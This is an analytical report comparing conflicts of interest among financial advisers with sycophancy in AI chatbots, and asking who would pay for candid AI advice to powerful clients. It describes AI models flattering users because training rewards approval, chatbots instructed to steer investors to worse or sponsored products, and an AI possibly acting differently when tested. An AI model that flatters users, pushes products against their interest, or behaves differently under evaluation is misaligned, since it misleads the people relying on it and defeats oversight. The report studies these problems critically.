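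Lang and colleagues found the opposite in their 2019 paper. After the rule took effect, European analysts issued more "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations and made profit forecasts that were easier for companies to beat, both of which executives like. The researchers suggest that analysts needed inside knowledge of companies more once they had to sell their work, so they flattered executives to get access.

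The forecasts could become more accurate and more favourable to companies at the same time. Suppose a company always earns 100p a share. An analyst who forecasts 90p half the time and 110p the other half is off by 10p each time, but shows no bias on average. An analyst who always forecasts 97p is off by only 3p, and the company beats the forecast every time.

The rise in "buy" recommendations is more ambiguous, because "hold" recommendations became rarer and extreme ones in both directions became more common. If an analyst goes from 40 buys, 40 holds and 20 sells to 48, 28 and 24, buys and sells have both risen by a fifth, so the analyst is more decisive but not more favourable. The abstract of the 2023 revision no longer mentions optimism, so relying heavily on this result would be unwise.

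By contrast, the 2019 version of *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* reports that the analysts who dropped coverage had been less accurate and more optimistic, and Solonaru and Tornea (2020), in a student thesis, found that analysts' bias fell after the rule. Buyers who had to spend their own money seem to have favoured accuracy, but the evidence that they favoured candour is mixed.

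An accurate profit forecast may also be welcome to the client. It is harder for an analyst to tell a manager that a share the manager already owns is a bad investment. Fang and colleagues cite a study that found analysts were more optimistic about shares their fund clients held, and unbundling does not remove the temptation to favour those shares. Many managers now score their research providers and adjust payments every three or six months. Researchers with access to those scores could compare them with the managers' holdings to see whether analysts who criticised a manager's investments were paid less afterwards, including when the criticism proved right.

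## How users respond to AI that disagrees with them

Chatbot users can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, whereas fund managers score their analysts every few months. Developers can then train the next version of the model on users' ratings. If users prefer answers that agree with them, this training can produce sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. This resembles a human adviser catering to clients, but it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

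Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Recent experiments have tested whether users accept AI answers that contradict them, and a few have tested whether users follow those answers. There is much less evidence on whether they would pay for such answers.

### How training on approval produces flattery

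In the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Suppose a user plans to put all his savings into one technology share. An encouraging reply would please 60% of users and score 0.5 for accuracy, while a critical reply would please 50% and score 0.9. If approval and accuracy count equally, the critical reply scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.1. The encouraging reply scores higher only if approval counts more than four times as much as accuracy. But developers often cannot check the accuracy of personal advice. If they train the model on approval alone, it learns to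 encourage the user, even though half of users would have been happy with the criticism.

Users also rate the advice long before they know how it turned out, which is a weakness of satisfaction surveys about human advisers too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

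Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

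Users complained about GPT-4o's tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

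The approval and the complaints could both have been genuine. Users may enjoy flattery at first but find it grating by the twentieth answer, which a short trial would miss. Or most users may have liked the new version slightly more while a minority hated it. If 90% of users rate a model 0.2 points higher and 10% rate it a full point lower, the average still rises by 0.08 points, and among hundreds of millions of users, the unhappy 10% can produce many complaints. OpenAI's account gives no figures that would distinguish between these explanations. The complaints were also about flattery obvious enough to notice, and the same users may not have minded subtler agreement.

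Users protested in the other direction a few months later. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many users, some of whom had come to treat the old model as a companion, demanded it back, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most users would have had to pay to choose it, so that figure understates how many people would have liked to keep it.

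Some subscribers were therefore probably paying partly for a more agreeable model. But the version they wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and they may have missed its warmth, its writing style or its familiarity. Neither episode shows how many users would have left because a model honestly disagreed with them.

### Experiments with agreeable and critical chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about quarrels. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people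 spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one side or the other.

Endorsement made participants feel more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale after the live conversations and by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined disputes. It also made them less willing to apologise or make amends. These effects did not depend on whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written the reply.

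Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations they also trusted the endorsing chatbot 8% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Some called it "objective" or "fair", so they may have believed they were getting candid advice.

The critical chatbot in the live experiment was not candid either. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It did this even to people who had done nothing wrong, and they had good reason to rate it lower. The imagined disputes were a fairer test because the criticism matched human readers' judgment, but the gap in willingness to return was also 13%.

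That gap is also fairly small, at about 0.6 points in the live experiment. This implies that people whom the chatbot had criticised for eight rounds still rated their likelihood of returning at about 4.7 out of 7, above the midpoint. A human adviser who criticised every client would do well to lose so little goodwill, though people who say they would return may not do so.

Naveed and Fain tested something closer to candour by running one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under four conditions. They told it to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic, or they gave it only the task (the default). When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct on 82% of questions, the default on 60% and the strongly sycophantic version on 9%.

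Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Its average satisfaction rating was still 3.76, and people talked to it for just as long. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the default.

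In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two simple complaint emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, with feedback from one of the versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so they gained nothing measurable from the more accurate one. Candid feedback might have helped more on a harder task.

The accuracy-first version may have lost approval because it disagreed or because it sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the replies in one experiment, and it made little difference to most ratings. Disagreement itself therefore probably lowers approval somewhat, at least in personal disputes.

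### Evidence that users don't want more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found more encouraging results. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including dividing money between investments, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot. Some talked to a default version and others to one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

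The default chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Among people who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart, and the chatbot narrowed this gap by about a fifth. It also made people's answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

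This is probably because people had already thought of the arguments for their own side, so they learned something new from even a few opposing arguments. The more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer opposing arguments and left the gap almost unchanged.

Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again (the average was 65%), although that difference could be due to chance. This last measure is better than an ordinary survey answer because the researchers gave some participants the chatbot they had asked for.

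These findings seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, possibly because the experiments compared different things. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a default model against a more agreeable one, but not against a more critical one. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the alternative was much harsher. Naveed and Fain tested both directions, and only the move towards criticism changed the ratings. All three results would make sense if companies had already made their models about as agreeable as users like. Competition would then do little to increase sycophancy, but a company that reduced it would lose some approval.

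The kind of question probably matters too. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were keener to consult the chatbot about complex decisions and ones with a correct answer, and less keen to consult it about moral ones. A correction is more useful to someone calculating a probability than to someone describing an argument with her sister.

Users also differ in their preferences. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.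 So 45% of users chose a different chatbot when they could compare the sycophantic one with alternatives. They could be a large market, although they didn't have to pay for their choice and some wanted neutrality more than challenge.

### AI advice on investments

In a 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors, 54% had used AI to get information about investments. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites the survey and reports an experiment at the University of Bayreuth on the effects of using an investment chatbot to sell something.

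Participants decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds tracking the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3%. For somebody who invested all 100 units each time, the first fund left 89.2% of the money after charges and the second left 91.2%. For somebody who invested 50 each time, the first fund was better. The better fund depended on how much a participant invested, not on how the market performed, but participants had to do some arithmetic to identify it.

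The researchers picked one of the funds at random and told the chatbot, or paid a human adviser, to promote it. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary people earning a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
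| Professional advisers earning a commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Investors followed bad advice less readily than good advice. Assuming nobody moved against the recommendation, the chatbot with no stated owner persuaded about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen wrongly, but only 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly. It still misled many capable people. Among those who had invested larger amounts, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when this chatbot promoted the worse fund.

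Telling investors that the bank had a stake in their choice did not reduce the chatbot's influence. But in the Boston video experiment, people trusted advisers less when the advisers described earning a commission. The Bayreuth disclosure was vaguer. Investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. A warning that the bank earned more from the recommended fund might have worked better.

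Investors also had little reason to check the chatbot's claims, because at average returns, choosing the worse fund cost an investor who put in 100 units each time only about 6 pence. They had no favourite fund to defend, so the experiment measured how much they trusted a chatbot, not how they reacted when it contradicted them.

A chatbot can also give poor investment advice without anyone telling it to. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, found that the portfolios language models suggested tended to chase trends, concentrate on particular countries and industries, and favour active management and higher fees. These are the same mistakes that the Boston auditors presented to human advisers or heard from them. The models probably learned them from what people write about investing, so reducing sycophancy might not remove them.

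Users may not notice when an AI adviser gives them bad advice. Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and others, in which AI advisers could recommend unsuitable investments when they failed to identify what a client wanted. The study's 64 participants were more satisfied with an adviser that had an extroverted personality, although it gave worse advice.

### Subscriptions, advertising and referral fees

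Like a flat-fee adviser, a company funded by chatbot subscriptions earns no commissions but still has a reason to keep its customers happy.

It would be hard to charge extra for disagreement, because users can ask almost any chatbot to criticise their plans. In November 2025 OpenAI added a "Candid" personality to ChatGPT's settings, alongside friendlier ones, at no extra charge. If many people chose it, that would show some acceptance of candour, especially if they kept it on after it had criticised something they cared about.

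Some companies have begun to earn money from what users buy. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on each sale. In February 2026 it began testing advertisements in the United States for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what the model wrote. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, and promoted this in television advertisements. Anthropic was promising advice free of conflicts of interest, but such advice may still not be candid.

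Research on sponsored recommendations gives some reason to worry about where this could lead. Greubel and colleagues describe an experiment by Salvi and others in which persuasive chatbots got more people to choose sponsored products, and labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. They also cite tests by Wu and others in which commercial incentives led models to favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest. These tests built sponsors into the models' task, so the results do not show that advertising already affects the answers of any company's models.

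The temptation could easily become large. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If a broker paid $200 for each new customer, one successful referral would bring in almost as much as a year's subscription, while advising the subscriber to repay the mortgage would bring in nothing extra.

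## Where the comparison with AI advisers to powerful clients holds and fails

Most clients in the financial studies were deciding what to do with their own savings. Advocates of AI advisers are more concerned with people whose decisions affect millions of others, such as heads of government, chief executives and the leaders of AI laboratories.

### The case for advising the powerful

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that most of the risk of human extinction comes from "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful person wants humanity to die out or AI systems to take over, so a disaster would probably result from misjudging the danger. The essay estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it. It recommends giving governments and leading AI companies early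 demonstrations of what good AI advice can do.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes how this advice might work. Before a decision, a briefing tool would ask the client what matters to her, search her documents, look up similar cases and look for weak points in each option. A coach would ask questions and push back. A "guardian angel" would watch her e-mail and other work, and step in when she seemed about to do something she would regret. It might show a discreet visual cue, warn her explicitly or, optionally, alert a trusted outsider. The client would still make the decision.

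Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, favours training advisers to imitate people considered wise. Goldhaber imagines every government consulting AI advisers. Each would then know that its rivals were weighing similar advice, and agreements would become easier to reach. He insists that nobody should build the advisers to promote a particular policy, because that would destroy trust in them.

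Forethought advocates AI coaches but concedes that the people who would gain most from one may be among the least likely to use it. It worries about this especially for leaders in governments and AI laboratories. It suggests that the first buyers of briefing tools and guardian angels might be organisations in fields such as finance, law and healthcare that want to avoid costly mistakes.

### A chief executive who ignored two warnings

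Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected an extra payment of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

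Krafton's lawyers had warned its chief executive that dismissing the leaders of a studio it had bought would not cancel the earnout payment and would expose the company to legal risk. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger) describes how he then turned to a chatbot, which Fortune (2026) identifies as ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that the payment would be "difficult to cancel", then gave him a detailed plan for pressuring the studio and taking control of it.

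Krafton followed most of the plan and dismissed the studio's three leaders in July 2025. In March 2026 the court reinstated the studio's chief executive and gave the studio 258 more days to earn the payment. By July, Krafton was due to pay employees more than $250 million, according to GamingBolt's *Subnautica 2 Studio CEO Departs Again*.

The case became public because it went to court. When an executive drops a bad plan after a chatbot's warning, no court judgment records it. But Kim did receive candid advice. An adviser built to challenge him might have kept objecting instead of drafting the plan, but Kim could then have opened a different chatbot.

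### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist could argue from the financial evidence as follows:

1. Most investors do without candid advice when they can refuse it or see its price.
2. They do so mainly because they dislike being contradicted.
3. Powerful people resemble investors in this respect.
4. If the client won't pay for an adviser, nobody else will.
5. Therefore, nobody will fund AI advisers that challenge powerful people.

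The evidence broadly indicates that most investors do without candid advice, but clients of Vanguard's hybrid advice service agreed to pay for a plan that replaced much of what they had chosen.

It is much less clear that they do so because they dislike contradiction. The German customers refused free advice before hearing it, the Boston video persuaded most people who favoured active funds to choose an index fund, and the Indian insurance agents may have been wrong to fear that contradicting clients would cost them sales.

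A pessimist who drops the claim about motives, and predicts only that powerful people will refuse candid advice for the same reasons as investors, still needs to know what those reasons are, because a better adviser could overcome distrust or reduce the effort of following advice. Powerful people also differ from investors in several ways that may affect whether the comparison holds. Whether anyone else would pay for leaders to get candid advice depends on who else loses when leaders make mistakes.

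### Differences in the client's position

Powerful clients have more to gain from accurate advice than ordinary clients do, and their staff can check the adviser's facts. If a decision puts $1 billion at risk, lowering the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $10 million. These advantages should increase demand for candour, but pension boards had similar ones and still paid for fund recommendations of doubtful value. Knowing more doesn't make clients welcome contradiction, either. In the Boston video experiment, knowledgeable participants penalised contradiction more than others did, although mostly when the advice was weak.

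Some bad decisions become obvious quickly, as when Kim lost in court less than nine months after the dismissals. The results of others, such as a foreign policy or the release of a new AI model, may take years to appear. An investor can look up what another fund returned, but a prime minister has no way to see what would have happened under another policy. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI forecasters will win trust by building a record of accurate predictions. It describes a greater risk with questions where nobody can check the answer, because training on what people find helpful could reward persuasiveness over truth. Demand for candour should therefore be strongest for frequent decisions with clear results, which are often not the ones that most concern the advocates.

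Powerful clients also lose ground to rivals when they make mistakes. A saver with an expensive fund ends up poorer but stays in the market, whereas a company with a bad strategy may lose its customers. Competition therefore makes candour more valuable when it prevents such a mistake, but less valuable when the advice is to slow down. An AI laboratory that delays a release for safety reasons may lose business to a competitor that does not, even if the advice was sound. Goldhaber hopes that rivals will hear similar advice, but this helps only if each believes that the other will act on it.

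Powerful clients also can't hand over decisions as easily as investors can. Robo-advisers improved many portfolios by making trades clients would not have made themselves. In the Krafton case, the judge said company directors and officers must exercise independent human judgment, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court*. An AI adviser therefore has to persuade a chief executive, which is harder than trading on an investor's behalf.

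### Differences in the adviser

Each consultation with an AI costs very little. This matters less to powerful clients, who could always afford advice, than to someone with £20,000 in savings, but it lets them ask for advice far more often. But frequent checks bring false alarms. Suppose a chief executive makes 1,000 decisions a year, ten of which are serious mistakes. An adviser that catches eight of the ten and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound decisions will give her about 58 warnings, about 50 of them false, and she may well switch it off. Forethought expects that guardian angels will need to be highly reliable before users tolerate them.

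Low running costs also make losing clients more expensive for the seller, because serving fewer clients saves almost nothing. In the earlier example of two human advisers, this alone raises the premium the candid one must charge from 20% to 50%.

Instant advice may also be less useful than slower advice. A foresight practitioner commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* argues that much of the value of scenario planning comes from bringing the relevant people together to think about the future, and that few people may read the resulting report.

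Researchers can test AI advisers far more thoroughly than human ones. The Boston audit took about five months to complete 284 visits. A tester could have an AI advise 5,000 simulated chief executives who favour an acquisition and 5,000 who oppose it, all with identical companies, and compare how often it approves the deal in each group. The tester would not need to know whether approval was the right answer. If the AI ignores the executives' opinions, the two approval rates will rarely differ by more than two percentage points. With 71 clients in each group, roughly as in Boston, chance could produce a gap of 16 points.

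Forethought wants independent evaluators to publish simulated tests of AI advisers' candour, including whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. The results would make candour easier to sell, because buyers could verify it. But an AI could pass the consistency test by giving everyone the same bad advice, or behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. Clients who prefer agreement could also use the published results to find the most agreeable adviser.

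AI advisers are easy to change, which is a serious obstacle to candour. A client who dismisses a trusted human adviser loses years of shared history, whereas a one-sentence instruction can make a chatbot more supportive. The client could guard against this by choosing the settings before any particular decision comes up and letting only someone else change them. Choosing early is best because, as Forethought suggests, people may be keener to invest in truth-finding methods before they learn that the methods will contradict their beliefs.

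Concerns about confidentiality also tend to reduce demand for candid advice. To get good advice, a client has to reveal awkward facts, and powerful people have more of these to protect. The court quoted Kim's chatbot conversations at length as evidence of his motives, and he admitted deleting some of the logs. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, from the law firm Sidley, warns that executives' prompts may not have the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer do. A written warning that the client ignored could be especially damaging, so she may prefer not to ask. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a related problem in medicine, where giving an AI more information about a patient makes it more useful if it shares the decision-maker's aims and more harmful if it does not. A system that runs on the client's own computers and keeps no record would reduce the legal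 risk but make the adviser harder to audit.

The last difference in the adviser's position is the client's power over the adviser. A retail client can only leave, but a head of government can end a human adviser's career. An AI has no career to protect, but its developer does have something to protect, especially if the government is both a large customer and its regulator. The leader of an AI laboratory may even consult a model that her own company trains. Goldhaber warns that AI companies have a strong incentive to make their models play down catastrophic risks.

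### Decisions that harm other people

A retail investor who buys a poor fund bears the loss herself, so the most she would rationally pay to avoid it is close to what avoiding it is worth to everyone. But a powerful client may bear only a small part of the loss from a bad decision. Suppose a decision could cause harm H, of which the client bears a share s. Advice that lowers the probability of that harm by d is worth dsH to the client and dH to everyone together.

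Suppose the leader of an AI laboratory is deciding whether to release a model now or spend two months making it safe. Releasing it now would add $400 million in profit but carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The company is worth $20 billion and cannot lose more than that, so it would bear a fifth of the harm.

| | The company | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from releasing now | $400 million | $400 million |
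| Expected damage | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Result of releasing now | Gains $200 million | Lose $600 million |

(The table leaves out any benefit that customers would get from having the model earlier.)

A candid adviser would give the leader these figures, and if she cared only about the company, she would still release the model. She would have little reason to pay for advice that would not change her decision, and she might even prefer not to hear it, since knowing about the risk could make her liable. Making the company pay for more of the damage could change her decision. If the company had to insure against the full $100 billion at a fair price, the insurance would cost $1 billion, which is more than the extra profit, so the company would wait.

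Sometimes the client gains directly from harming others. If Kim's plan had worked, Krafton would have kept about $192 million that it owed under its agreement with the studio's sellers. Suppose that losing in court cost an extra $20 million. Krafton would then have gained money on average if the plan had more than about a 9% chance of success. An adviser who told Kim that the plan had a 15% chance would have given him a financial reason to go ahead.

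Advocates answer that the worst disasters would also harm the people who cause them, so a leader who would die in a catastrophe has a strong personal reason to want an honest estimate of the danger. Many leaders also care about other people and their own reputations. But this answer covers only some decisions. A skilled and candid adviser could make a ruthless client more effective, and Forethought acknowledges that people can make decisions that they endorse and that are "bad for the world".

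### Other possible funders

Someone other than the client could pay for the adviser. The table compares the candidates.

| Funder | What the funder gains | Whom the adviser would fear to offend |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Fewer mistakes that hurt the client | The client |
| A board or shareholders | Smaller losses for the company, and some protection from blame | Directors, and a chief executive who has influence over them |
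| An insurer | Fewer claims | The insurer, which may want too much caution |
| A government | Less harm to the public | Ministers and officials |
| A charity | Less harm of the kind it exists to prevent | Donors, and the leaders whose cooperation it needs |
| An AI developer | A better product and reputation | Large customers, regulators and its own executives |

Within companies, boards are the most natural buyers of candid advice, because they already oversee the chief executive and bear the blame if she fails. But they have little financial reason to pay for warnings about harm to outsiders, unless the company would be liable for it.

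Insurers already cover directors against some lawsuits. If a policy covers a $50 million claim and an adviser lowers the yearly chance of that claim from 2% to 1.5%, the insurer saves $250,000 a year on average. The insurer could offer a discount to companies that use the adviser, but it would probably want proof that executives consult the adviser, which would make the confidentiality problem worse. The insurer would also gain nothing from preventing harm that the policy excludes.

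Governments and charities have the best reason to care about harm to third parties. But the leader of an AI laboratory may suspect that a government-funded adviser will report to the government, and a head of government cannot easily rely on an adviser that her own ministers control. Forethought suggests a non-partisan agency to inform government decisions, and wants opposition parties to get access to powerful AI advice at about the same time as those in office.

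Forethought expects the best tools to require a lot of computing power, which makes AI companies, governments and major philanthropists the likely funders. It doubts that many organisations have both the money and the right incentives. As a compromise, it proposes that smaller public-interest groups evaluate tools that larger organisations build. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that funders could speed up adoption by preparing important institutions to use the tools. That preparation matters because clients may ignore advice even when someone else pays for it, as the German brokerage found when it offered free advice.

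### A chief executive chooses an adviser

Suppose a chief executive favours a large acquisition and can choose between two equally skilled AI advisers that charge the same fee. Both can recognise a bad deal, but the agreeable one supports her plans unless she asks for criticism, which she rarely does. The challenging one objects whenever it thinks she is wrong.

There is a 70% chance that the deal is good and would earn the company $100 million, and a 30% chance that it is bad and would lose $200 million. With the agreeable adviser she always goes ahead, and the company gains $10 million on average. The challenging adviser warns her about every bad deal and persuades her to drop half of them, which saves $30 million on average. It also talks her out of one good deal in 20, at an average cost of $3.5 million. The company is $26.5 million better off on average with the challenging adviser.

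Her pay and shares rise or fall by 1% of the company's gains and losses, so she would gain $265,000 by choosing the candid adviser. But she would give up $400,000 to avoid the arguments, the delays and the risk of looking weak in front of colleagues, so she chooses the agreeable one.

| Assumptions | Her gain from being challenged | Her cost | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $265,000 | $400,000 | Agreeable |
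| Her stake is 3% | $795,000 | $400,000 | Challenging |
| Her stake is 3%, but outsiders bear half the loss from a bad deal | $345,000 | $400,000 | Agreeable |
| Her stake is 1%, but she drops 80% of bad deals after a warning | $445,000 | $400,000 | Challenging |
| Her stake is 1%, and half of failed deals cost her a job worth $5 million to her | $640,000 | $400,000 | Challenging |
| As in the row above, but a failure after a recorded warning costs her another $3 million | $640,000 | $850,000 | Agreeable |

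The amounts are invented, but they show that her choice depends on more than whether she likes criticism. Holding her responsible for failures makes the challenging adviser more attractive, while punishing her for ignoring a recorded warning can make her avoid being warned. A board that wanted her to choose the challenging adviser could promise not to read its warnings, but it would then lose a way to check on her.

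A board acting in the company's interest would pick the challenging adviser in every row, because the company gains at least $11.5 million each time. The board could compensate the executive for the nuisance and the company would still be far better off. But the gain depends on the executive dropping some bad deals. If she dropped fewer than about 6% of them, the company would lose more from good deals dropped over false alarms than it gained from avoiding bad ones.

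AI advice may be cheap enough that a powerful client could consult a challenging adviser before signing a contract and use an agreeable one for everything else. The risk is that she will keep consulting advisers until one supports her plan.
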